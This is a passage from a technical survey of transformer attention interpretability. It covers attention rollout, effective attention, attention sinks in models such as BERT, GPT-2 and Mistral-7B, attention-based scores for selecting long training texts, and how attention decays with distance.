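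Separators and punctuation became less prominent on four of the five tasks. The exception was a set of movie-review sentences averaging about 25 tokens, where the theory predicts little difference. The classification token kept its weight, which conflicts with what Kobayashi and colleagues found using vector lengths.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the original proof considered how a head uses its weights but not how it produces them. A head computes its scores from queries and keys, which also have 64 entries in a standard model, so it can't produce every map, and it may be unable to produce some of the alternatives. They conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues claimed, though still not unique. This weakens the claim about alternative maps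 but not the arithmetic behind effective attention, since the discarded part still multiplies to zero.

I think a bigger problem is that the remaining numbers are hard to interpret. They can be negative and need not sum to 1. In the example, with the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the second token supplies 1.6 of the output of 2, but effective attention gives the third token the largest value. The example is extreme, with only three tokens and one-number values, but it shows that effective attention can remove an irrelevant pattern without identifying which token supplied the content. Effective attention also leaves the weights for a short text unchanged, even if a separator's vector is close to zero, because it removes only what cancels exactly. It requires a matrix decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads.

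### Multiplying the maps across layers

Neither vector lengths nor effective attention deals with information that reaches a token indirectly. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout for this. They average the heads in each layer, mix the resulting map $A$ with the identity matrix $I$ (1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere), which stands for the residual stream, and multiply the results for all $L$ layers:

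$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

In an example with three tokens (far, middle and last), the middle token gives a weight of 0.8 to the far token in layer 1, and the last token gives 0.8 to the middle token in layer 2. The last token gives the far token zero weight in both layers. Rollout averages each map with the identity matrix, which halves the two 0.8 weights to 0.4, and then multiplies the maps. This links the last token to the far token with a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

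The factor of one half is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Without the residual stream, the link would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If each hop passed on 19 percent, the average share from other tokens that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT-base, the link would be about 0.04.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small 6-layer bidirectional model trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each input token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Then they compared these changes with the attention from the classification token, whose final vector the model uses for its answer.

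Over 2,000 sentences, the last-layer rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the raw weights. In the first layer, the raw weights did better, at 0.69 against 0.32 for rollout. This is stronger evidence than a cleaner-looking heatmap because the comparison is with an intervention. But it comes from a small model and single sentences, and the result was much weaker for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that was fine-tuned to classify sentiment. Its last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

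Rollout also ignores vector lengths. If a token attends strongly to a separator that contributes almost nothing, rollout counts the full weight and passes it on through every later layer.

### Rollout in causal models

Abnar and Zuidema warned that their method would be biased towards early tokens in a causal model. The first token can attend only to itself, so any path through the layers that reaches it stays there. Every other token gives some weight to earlier tokens, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

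The effect can be very strong. Suppose that in each layer every later token gives 57 percent of its attention to the first token, the average Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2. Rollout halves this to 28.5 percent, so in each layer the other tokens keep at most 71.5 percent of the influence they had. After 12 layers, rollout would trace about 98 percent of every token's content to the first token, which in GPT-2 is mostly a sink.

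Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that if the query and key matrices and the combined effect of the value matrices stay bounded, the weight in the product of the causal maps converges to the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. Restricting attention to a sliding window slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract it, so at a given depth the most influential token can lie between the first token and the current one. The proof leaves out residual connections.

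This theory describes influence as rollout defines it, which differs from the influence measured in large models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in ten causal models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. It used gradients to estimate how much each input position affects the model's prediction, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end than in the middle.

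To compare two profiles, they calculated how far influence would have to move along the text, on average, to turn one into the other. As a fraction of the text's length, this was 0.62 for rollout without the residual stream and 0.60, or about 150 places in a 256-token text, for the standard half-and-half version. The standard version is therefore almost as wrong as ignoring the residual stream. When they estimated the strength of attention in each layer from the sizes of the vectors, the error fell to 0.09, or about 23 places.

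In theory, any fixed positive mixing still collapses onto the first token if the model is deep enough. Collapse depends on whether the layers' mixing strengths add up to a finite total.

The improved version describes well how influence depends on position, but it does not map the dependencies in a particular text. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over texts, and for half of the models they removed the text's content from the attention maps entirely and kept only the position preferences. The close match therefore shows how much of average influence is independent of content. To find out whether a function call draws on its definition 200 tokens earlier, you would need the content-dependent influence that they averaged out.

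Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, argue that rollout doesn't measure what contributes to a prediction. They applied a gradient-based measure to four causal models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, with 10-word windows. In deeper layers, importance shifted towards recent positions and the preference for the first positions shrank, which is the opposite of what rollout gives.

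The two aren't quite comparable. The gradient measure gives the importance of a position in a given layer, not of the input word that started there, and by the last layer anything that matters must have reached the position that makes the prediction. Ten-word windows also reveal little about long-range dependencies. But even within them, the profiles were nearly identical for normal and scrambled text (correlations above 0.99), so position alone explains a lot.

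*AtMan* (2023) proposes a method that manipulates attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. The method scored 73.7 on finding the relevant words in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, while an adapted version of rollout scored 23.1 with the same causal model. Rollout's distortion can favour the end of the input as well as the start. On images, it put too much weight on the last two patches, perhaps because of the causal mask.

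### Which corrections change the answer for distant tokens

Weighting by vector length can reverse the ranking of a near and a far token, as in the table above. The BERT experiments give good evidence that much apparently long-range attention goes to separators that contribute little. They give less evidence that the correction makes distant words look more important, because Kobayashi and colleagues grouped tokens by type and frequency, not distance. Including the residual stream probably changes the map most, but it makes all tokens other than the current one look less important, whether near or far.

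Effective attention is identical to the raw map in short texts but can differ a lot in long ones, so it is relevant to distant tokens. I wouldn't use its values to rank them, though, for the reason given in the three-token example. Rollout is the only one of the three corrections that can represent a relay, because it multiplies maps across layers. The section on bracket matching and chained look-ups discusses whether trained models use relays. In a causal model, a high rollout value for an early token is weak evidence unless the same position scores lower on other texts.

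Protein researchers use yet another method, average product correction, which subtracts what a cell's row and column averages would predict.

Vector lengths and rollout are both still in use. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares raw maps with maps weighted by vector length for finding made-up passages in a model's output. Vision transformers attend in both directions between image patches, so the causal-mask objection to rollout doesn't apply to them, though rollout gives the same map whichever class the model predicts. For these models, *GMAR* (2025) adds gradient-based head weights to rollout, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses the original half-and-half formula.

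*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) studies rollout's mathematical properties and states that "information flow" in the paper refers to the rollout calculation, not to what happens to the model's internal vectors. Fewer people seem to have used effective attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) developed a variant of it that also accounts for the requirement that attention weights sum to 1.

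*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) measures a head's contribution by the average length of its output vectors, then uses zero ablation to test the head's causal effect. Because the length is computed from the head's summed output, it shows how much the head adds to the residual stream but not which tokens the information came from, whether the previous word or the first page.

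## Where attention goes in Mistral-7B: sinks, near tokens and far tokens

In BERT's middle layers, separator tokens receive over half of the attention but contribute little to the output. In causal language models, most of this low-impact attention goes to the first token instead. Tokens that receive attention this way, called sinks, take about 60 percent of all attention in Mistral-7B, so any figure for how far the model attends depends heavily on how the calculation treats them.

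### How the sinks came to light

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to run language models on text of unlimited length. To save memory, they stored the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, so the model could not attend to anything older. With 1,024 tokens stored, Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a 65,000-token book rose to 5,158, meaning the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 5,158 tokens. When they stored the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

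Losing a few tokens from the start of the book ruins predictions much later on, but this doesn't show a long-range dependency on what those tokens say. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the four opening tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. The model needed something in those positions, but the content hardly mattered. A deletion test should therefore include a second run with different content in the same place, to check whether the model uses what the deleted tokens say.

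Xiao and colleagues attribute the effect to the requirement that each row of the attention map sum to 1. The first token is a convenient place for a head's spare weight because every later token can attend to it. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the first token and 0.06 and 0.04 to two others, and the first token's value vector is close to zero. The head then adds very little to the residual stream. If you remove the first token, softmax rescales the other two weights to 0.60 and 0.40, and the head adds ten times as much of the same content. If many heads did this at once, it could plausibly ruin the predictions.

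### Weight without content

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) reports that the first token in Llama-3-8B has much shorter key and value vectors than other tokens. It still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

Gu and colleagues trained small models in which each head had an extra key with a value fixed at zero. About 73 percent of heads used the extra key as a sink, and none used the first token. When they instead fixed the value's length at 20, only 1.5 percent of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 26 percent used the first token. So sinks tend to form where the attention weight has the least effect on the output.

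A head counts as having a sink here if it gives the first token more than 30 percent of its attention on average, over texts of 64 tokens. By this measure, 97.5 percent of the heads in Mistral-7B have a sink on ordinary text, and 75 percent have one on random tokens. The share falls as texts get longer.

A vertical stripe in an attention map can mark either a token that contributes almost nothing or one that affects the model's output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds in vision transformers. Some heavily attended tokens had values less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting these values to zero barely changed the model's final vectors. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. Removing their contribution did change the final vectors. The two kinds look alike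 in a raw map, but weighting by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, would separate them.

### Why models develop sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 200 studies and finds several kinds of explanation for sinks, including the limits of softmax and circuits that produce extreme values. These two are compatible, since the first concerns why a sink is useful and the second how a model builds it.

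The best evidence for the softmax explanation comes from models whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that scores each token separately. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.1 to 2.5 percent, while validation loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the model builds the sink. Each head adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query. The first layer's feed-forward network gives the vector for position 1 a few very large entries, and the key matrices map those entries onto the direction of the query bias. As a result, nearly every query matches the first key.

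In 40-token inputs, the first position received 56 percent of the attention from tokens in the second half, averaged over layers 4 to 11. This fell to 1.7 percent when Ran-Milo and colleagues gave the first token the position vector for position 2, and to 25 percent when they removed the query bias. Blanking out the first token's own vector made no difference. They point out that models that lack one or another of these parts still have sinks, so those models must form them differently. Mistral-7B is one of these models, because it uses rotary position embedding instead of position vectors.

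The most relevant result for long-range dependencies comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied which positions counted towards the training loss. Normally every position counts, including the early ones, where the model has little preceding text to predict from.

| Positions counted in the loss | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
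| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

Changing the maximum length made little difference as long as short contexts were still included. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by reducing the influence of distant tokens when they aren't useful.

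The experiment is good evidence that training on short contexts causes most sinks, but the reason is less certain. A sink can shrink the head's whole output, but it can't by itself move weight from far tokens to near ones, because the ratio between any two other weights in a softmax doesn't depend on the sink's score. To favour nearby text, the head also has to give nearby tokens higher scores. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, also found that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink, although their models had only about 1 million parameters.

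### Maps from models with weaker sinks

Some newer models scale each head's output by a gate, a factor computed from the token's current vector. This lets a head contribute nothing without using a sink. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which gating cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent in a model with 15 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues got a similar result when heads had separate gates. In their experiment, 4.5 percent of heads had a sink when each entry of the output had its own gate, and 6.4 percent did with one gate per head, compared with 31.2 percent when all heads shared a single gate. Gating did not have this effect in the tiny models that Rizwan and colleagues trained.

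A gated model's map should have a much fainter first column, but that doesn't make it easier to interpret. Each row still sums to 1, so a head whose gate is nearly closed still has dark cells somewhere, perhaps on ordinary words. You would have to know the gate values to see how much those cells matter. Fesser and colleagues also found that gating in vision transformers removed the sinks with near-zero values but increased the number of sinks that add a shared vector.

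Another approach gives each head a separate sink that isn't a token, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1. The shortfall shows how much of the head's attention is idle. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports testing such a sink but leaving it out of the final design. In the test, it absorbed a lot of weight in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

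Kimi K3 has an advertised context of 1 million tokens and uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 layers, like most layers in Solar Open 2, have no ordinary attention map.

### A census of 1,024 heads

Mistral-7B uses ordinary softmax attention in every layer, so its maps contain sinks at full strength. Oskin measured where all 1,024 heads put their attention weight for 102,400 attending tokens, using 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. He counted as sinks the marker that opens the sequence, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that took more than 5 percent of a window's attention.

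Sinks received 59.8 percent of the raw attention weight overall, 84 percent in layer 2, and between 35 and 39 percent in layers 0 and 13. Oskin tested whether this weight does anything by spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the most recent 64 tokens. In the layers he tested, this did more harm than switching the head off, which fits the idea that the sink keeps unhelpful content out of the residual stream.

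He sorted the remaining weight into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current word. Weight on distant function words, such as articles, fitted none of them. The table groups the operations and shows their shares of raw weight, calculated by multiplying their shares of the remaining weight by 0.402.

| Where the weight goes | Share without sinks | Share of raw weight |
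| --- | --- | --- |
| Sinks | – | 59.8% |
| The token itself and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Repeated words and the tokens after them | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, quotes and brackets | 5.8% | 2.3% |

Either a fifth or a fourteenth of Mistral's attention goes to distant content words, depending on the denominator. Neither figure shows a strong preference for distant text. A token in the middle of a window has 65 candidates in the near group and roughly 900 in the two far groups, so an average near token gets around 20 times as much weight as an average far one.

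Far content words were the largest category for 490 of the 1,024 heads, but because the category is so large, a head can fall into it by spreading its weight thinly over hundreds of distant words without attending strongly to any of them. In the median head, the largest category held only 23 percent of the weight left after removing sinks. The share going to far content words was almost the same at every depth, at 18 to 19 percent, whereas Vig and Belinkov found that attention distance in GPT-2 grew towards the deepest layers. The two results use different measures and text lengths, so they don't directly conflict.

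### Correcting for distance

Removing the sinks still leaves near tokens much darker than far ones. Oskin corrects for this with a measure called lift, which divides the weight on a token by the head's average weight on tokens at about the same distance:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{weight on this token}}{\text{the head's mean weight at that distance}}$$

Suppose a head usually gives 0.10 of its attention to the previous token and 0.0005 to a token 300 places back. If it now gives 0.10 to the previous token and 0.002 to a particular word 300 places back, the lift (the weight divided by its usual value at that distance) is 1 for the previous token and 4 for the distant word. The distant word gets one-fiftieth of the previous token's weight, so its cell is fainter in a heatmap, but its weight is unusually high for its distance.

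Oskin used lift to measure how heads respond to repeated text. For example, a novel might contain "the old harbour bell" and, hundreds of tokens later, "the old harbour". The word "bell" then comes right after an earlier match for the last three tokens. If the later text were "a new harbour", only "harbour" would match.

Averaged over all heads, weighted by the attention each carries, the lift was 1.71 for tokens that followed a one-token match, 3.80 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more. Counting only tokens at least 65 places back changed none of these figures by more than a point, so the preference for longer matches doesn't come from nearby repetition. Some heads were far more selective, such as head 0 in layer 18, which had lifts of 21, 176 and 147 for the same three match lengths.

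Lift shows which tokens get more of a head's attention than others at the same distance, a pattern that is mostly hidden in a raw map. It doesn't show how large the weights are or whether they affect the output. If the average weight at a given distance is 0.0005, a lift of 20 means a weight of only 0.01.

### Which attention helps predict the next token

To see which of this attention carries useful information, Oskin used it to guess the next token. His rule finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that a group of heads attends to and copies the token that followed it. He added the rule to a simple forecaster based on the words of the text and measured how much more often the forecaster's top guess matched Mistral's. He chose the heads on one half of the novels and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves.

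| What the added rule copies from | Gain in agreement, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The occurrence that 16 "reader heads" attend to | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| An occurrence chosen by one of four rules that use only the text | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| The occurrence that all 1,024 heads together attend to, without sinks | 0.77 and 0.38 |
| The latest occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| The 16 heads with the most weight 17 to 64 tokens back | 0.29 and 0.27 |
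| The 16 heads with the most weight on far function words | 0.14 and 0.06 |

Thirteen of the 16 reader heads were the same in both halves, all in layers 15 to 22. These are also the layers that attend most strongly to planted facts in the same paper's tests. A gain of 1.6 points is small, but the rule applied to only 10 to 20 percent of positions. The comparison with all 1,024 heads also suggests that adding up attention maps across a whole model, even without its sinks, can hide the few informative heads.

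Text-only rules can produce more than half of the gain without using attention, and picking the occurrence with the longest matching run of words does almost as well as any of them. The heads still added about 0.9 points to the best of these rules. In about a tenth of the cases where the reader-head rule applied, the heads were right and the longest-match rule was wrong. For example, after "to pay the", the heads attended to "to tell the" in a scene just before, where the next word was "coach". In these cases, the passage the heads used usually shared no preceding words with the current one. The median distance back to it was 72 tokens in one half and 127 in the other, and a tenth of the distances were more than 695 and 870 tokens, respectively.

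Oskin concludes that the far function words act like sinks. If so, about two thirds of Mistral's raw attention is idle. The evidence for this is weaker than for the reader heads, because the rule only detects copying. Attention to the previous token also added almost nothing (at most 0.08 points), though it presumably helps build up the meaning of the current phrase. The heads with the most weight on far function words are mainly in layer 0. Gibson found heads in GPT-2's first layer whose broad averages over earlier text help identify the kind of writing, and a copying rule would miss such a contribution.

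### What the exclusion rule may hide

The census identified the reader heads by their behaviour, and Oskin did not ablate any of them. Agreement between the copying rule and the model's output suggests that these heads supply the copied token, but another part of the model could be supplying it without changing the heads' attention maps. The result would be much stronger if switching off the 16 heads stopped Mistral from producing these tokens.

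The rule for excluding sinks may also remove real long-range attention. It excludes the first 64 positions, which removes the longest links in every window. If a window opens by introducing a character and a token 1,500 places later attends to that name, the census counts the link as a sink. A word could also pass the 5 percent threshold because it is important to many later tokens. Excluding every line break looks too broad as well. At layer 2, the residual vectors of the opening marker and the first line break were over 600 times as long as the median token's, a typical sign of a sink, but those of later line breaks were ordinary in length.

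If the rule is wrong in these ways, sinks receive less than 60 percent of attention and distant content receives more than 7.4 percent. The size of the error is unclear because the 60 percent combines all the excluded tokens. The figures come from works of fiction in windows of 2,048 tokens, and Oskin notes that the shares for sinks and distant content depend on window length.

### Removing sinks from a model that reads images

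The census left sinks out of its calculation without changing the model, whereas Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, removed them from running models. These were vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and split the image into tokens. In seven of the ten models, a few image tokens outside the object in question received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image.

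The keys of these tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. Zhang and colleagues changed only the component of the keys in that direction and left the queries and values unchanged. In the four affected models with full attention in every layer, the most attended image token was never on the object in question before the change, but was on it in 16 to 72 percent of images afterward.

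The answers hardly changed. Accuracy moved by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first token of the answer were nearly identical. The image sinks had held 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the attention output, measured by vector length. Their weight went back to the text sink, and the object received no more attention than before. In a separate test, forcing the freed weight onto the image raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times but didn't improve accuracy.

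The exception was Gemma-4, where most layers attend only within a sliding window and the question comes too late in the input to attend to the text sink. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, and their value vectors have ordinary length. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same change to the 12-billion-parameter version, the predicted probabilities shifted over 100 times as much as in the other four models, and the heatmap still didn't show where the object was.

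## Far attention used as a score for text and for recall

Oskin sorted attention by distance to find out what Mistral's heads do. Two other studies reduce attention maps to a single number. Wu and colleagues grade training texts by how much attention reaches far back. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) ask whether models whose attention fades faster with distance also recall less.

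### How LongAttn scores a text

Wu and colleagues wanted to extend a Llama-3 model to 32,768 tokens, and suspected that many long texts give a model little practice at linking distant passages. Their method, LongAttn, runs each text through only the first layer of Llama-3.1 and takes that layer's attention map $M$. For every token $n$, it adds up the weight on tokens at least $k$ = 8,192 places back, then averages over all $L$ = 32,768 tokens:

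$$DS = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=k+1}^{L}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n-k} M_{n,i}$$

$DS$ is the dependency strength. The first 8,192 tokens have no tokens far enough before them, so they count as zero and the highest possible value is 0.75.

A map reaches 0.75 if every token attends only to the first one, which would be a pure attention sink. This is one reason why Wu and colleagues use the first layer, since sinks are stronger in deeper ones. They also add a correction, $DU$, which is minus the variance of the far weights. A few very dark cells raise the variance and so lower the score. The final score combines the two:

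$$LDS = z(DS) + 0.5\,z(DU)$$

Here $z$ converts a value into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average across texts. A text one standard deviation above average in both far attention and variance gets a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

They scored about 36 billion tokens of scientific papers, books and code, and kept the highest-scoring texts of each kind. This took 50 GPU-hours with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 100 with the 70-billion-parameter version. ProLong, an earlier method that measures how much one segment of a text helps to predict another, took 600 GPU-hours with the 8-billion-parameter model.

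### What uniform attention would score

Suppose that the layer ignored the text and spread its attention evenly. Token $n$ would then give each of its $n$ candidates a weight of $1/n$, and a share $(n-k)/n$ would fall at least $k$ places back. That is 0.5 for token 16,384 and 0.75 for the last token. Averaged over the whole text:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=k+1}^{L}\frac{n-k}{n}\;\approx\;0.75-0.25\ln 4\;\approx\;0.40$$

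With the 70-billion-parameter model, the average dependency strength was 0.43 for papers, 0.40 for books and 0.39 for code. So a typical text scores about the same as it would with an attention map that contains no information about the text.

The variance of the far weights in the real maps averages between 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ and 8.5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas uniform attention would give less than 10⁻⁹. The first layer therefore does favour particular distant tokens, but the sum does not reflect this, and the correction lowers the score for it. A perfectly uniform map would have a lower variance than any text in the collection, so among books and code it would get an above-average final score.

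Scores for individual texts range from 0.18 to 0.59, so the score could still separate better texts from worse ones, depending on what makes a first layer attend far back.

### What a first layer has to work with

In the first layer, a token's query and key depend only on the token and its position, because no attention has yet moved information between tokens. The query for "she" is therefore unaffected by the other words in the sentence. A head can use it to find earlier women's names, but not to identify which woman the sentence is about. First-layer far attention thus depends on which words a text contains and how far apart they are. Shuffling the chapters of a novel would probably change the score little, although the plot would no longer make sense.

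Stitching together unrelated texts would change the mix of words more, and a far-attention score might reflect that. In *LADM*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with their own score. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 32,768-token texts and added up its attention between 128-token spans. Across 1,000 samples, whole documents had more attention between distant spans than samples assembled from shorter pieces. This is better evidence than LongAttn's that far attention responds to a property of the text. Vocabulary may still explain part of the difference, because a single document repeats its own names and terms.

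LADM rewards uneven attention, which LongAttn penalizes. It leaves out the first span and the four nearest ones, gives more weight to longer distances, and multiplies by the standard deviation of the remaining scores. Chen and colleagues reason that uneven attention reflects varied dependencies. Each group found its own term helped. Dropping the standard deviation lowered LADM's average on LongBench, a set of practical long-text tasks, from 37.8 to 36.9. Dropping the variance penalty lowered LongAttn's retrieval average from 80.8 to 78.3 with 3 billion training tokens, but only from 82.3 to 82.1 with 5 billion.

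The two terms don't strictly contradict each other, because LADM compares whole spans after removing the most likely sink, while LongAttn compares single tokens with the sink included. But if opposite corrections both lead to slightly better models, the improvement is weak evidence that either score measures dependencies in the text.

### Do the chosen texts train better models?

Wu and colleagues continued training Llama-3 on texts chosen in different ways, then tested the models on LongBench and RULER, a synthetic benchmark of long inputs. Eight of RULER's 13 tasks are needle tasks, in which the model must find items planted in a long text.

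| Training texts | Needle tasks | All of RULER | LongBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 5 billion tokens | 78.2 | 66.4 | 24.5 |
| ProLong, 5 billion | 81.2 | 67.7 | 26.9 |
| LongAttn with the 8B model, 5 billion | 82.3 | 69.0 | 27.5 |
| LongAttn with the 70B model, 5 billion | 85.2 | 69.9 | 26.8 |
| Random, 20 billion | 81.8 | 73.0 | 28.2 |

LongAttn beats random selection at equal size in all three columns. Its 5 billion selected tokens also beat 20 billion random ones, as Wu and colleagues emphasize, but only on the needle tasks. The larger random sample wins on RULER as a whole and on LongBench. On RULER's aggregation tasks, where the answer depends on words spread over the whole text, LongAttn's models scored 45.4 and 42.7, against 49.0 for the model trained on random texts.

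The 7-point gain of the 70B version comes entirely from two needle tasks, in which the model must pick one planted item out of many similar ones. Its scores on them rose from 56.4 to 84.8 and from 11.8 to 46.8, while its scores on the other six tasks were slightly worse on average. On the harder needle task, the 70B version scored 35.0, 19.8, 46.8 and 34.4 with 1, 3, 5 and 10 billion selected tokens. These scores vary erratically, so some of the lead at 5 billion may be luck.

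In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison, with three training runs per method and texts of 128,000 tokens. They left out LongAttn and LADM because attention maps are hard to compute at that length. Their best method scores a text by the share of its tokens that become much easier to predict when the scoring model gets a long context instead of a short one. This measures long-range dependency through prediction, as Scheibner and colleagues did for English, and needs no attention map.

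Training on 6 billion tokens of text chosen this way gave an average RULER score of 81.3, against 78.0 for random long texts, and results varied by only about 0.1 between runs. The gains were mostly in retrieval, with no consistent improvement in aggregation or variable tracking. LongAttn's gains were similar, so choosing texts with strong long-range links, by either kind of score, seems to help mainly with retrieval. It is still unknown how scores based on far attention compare with prediction-based ones at 128,000 tokens.

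### How attention falls between 5 and 95 tokens

Dangal and Shakya work at much shorter distances. For each model they took 100 samples of Wikipedia text, cut to at most 512 tokens, and recorded how much attention randomly chosen tokens gave to the token exactly $d$ places back. They averaged over all layers and heads. Then they computed what they call degradation, the percentage by which this average falls below its value at 5 tokens:

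$$\text{Degradation}(d) = \left(1-\frac{\text{Attn}(d)}{\text{Attn}(5)}\right)\times 100\%$$

The table gives the mean weight, with the degradation in brackets.

| Tokens back | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.0184 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 |
| 10 | 0.0089 (52%) | 0.0061 (45%) | 0.0070 (38%) |
| 20 | 0.0045 (76%) | 0.0037 (67%) | 0.0048 (58%) |
| 50 | 0.0019 (90%) | 0.0016 (85%) | 0.0024 (79%) |
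| 80 | 0.0015 (92%) | 0.0011 (90%) | 0.0021 (82%) |
| 95 | 0.0017 (91%) | 0.0014 (87%) | 0.0022 (81%) |

A fourth model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, followed the same general pattern. Models with more layers tended to lose attention more slowly.

The curve looks more like a power law than the exponential decline followed by a plateau that Dangal and Shakya describe. An exponential curve halves every fixed number of tokens. GPT-2's attention halves between 5 and 10 tokens, halves again between 10 and 20, and almost halves between 25 and 50, so it roughly halves with each doubling of the distance. At that rate, a twentieth of the weight at 5 tokens remains at 100 tokens, whereas less than a hundred-thousandth would remain if attention halved every 5 tokens. Zhang (2026), in *Attention's Gravitational Field*, also argues for a power law, though his only experiments are on a three-layer translation model.

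The measured attention jumps at a distance of exactly 100 tokens. In LLaMA-1B it is 3.7 times the level at 5 tokens, and in OPT 2.6 times. In GPT-2 it is about nine times the level at 95 tokens. Dangal and Shakya attribute the jump to the first token of the text, an attention sink that is exactly 100 places before some of the sampled tokens, and they exclude that distance.

They also note that part of the decline could be arithmetic. Early tokens have few tokens to attend to, so each one gets a large share of the attention, and early tokens contribute only to the averages for short distances. In a 512-token text, uniform attention would appear to fall by 53 percent between distances of 5 and 80 tokens if every token with a long enough past counted. However, the jump occurs only at 100, which suggests that the sampled tokens all start around position 100. If so, every distance uses the same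 tokens and uniform attention would give a flat line, so most of the decline is a real preference for nearby tokens.

### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya tested whether more attention to function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) would help a model use its context. They suspected that these words act as relays, each carrying information a short way forward. They added a constant to the attention scores of all function words, in every head and layer, before the softmax. The largest constant was 2, which multiplies each function word's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before the softmax normalizes the row.

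Five tokens back, the mean attention weight on function words rose 16 percent in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and 24 percent in LLaMA-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs.

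Unlike a correlation, this tests the causal claim, but the null result has some weaknesses:

- The check covers only a distance of 5 tokens, and the most important null results are at 40 to 90.
- A 7.4-fold boost should raise the final weights by much more than a quarter, unless function words already had about 80 percent of the attention. Either they did, or the check didn't capture the real shift.
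- The only formula the paper gives for degradation is the one for attention weights, so it isn't clear what the percentage points measure.
- A uniform boost to all heads could cancel out, helping some heads and disrupting others.

Two other experiments in the paper suggest that function words do matter. In OPT, replacing the prepositions before a target word with line breaks reduced the word's probability more than replacing random content words did, at 16 of 21 distances. In GPT-2, inserting commas at likely phrase boundaries harmed predictions 80 tokens later about a quarter as much as inserting random content words did. The content words went into random places, so position may explain some of the difference.

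Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the content of their vectors, not through how much attention they get. This is plausible, because giving a preposition more weight only adds more of the same value vector, while replacing the preposition changes the vector itself.

### Does faster decay mean worse recall?

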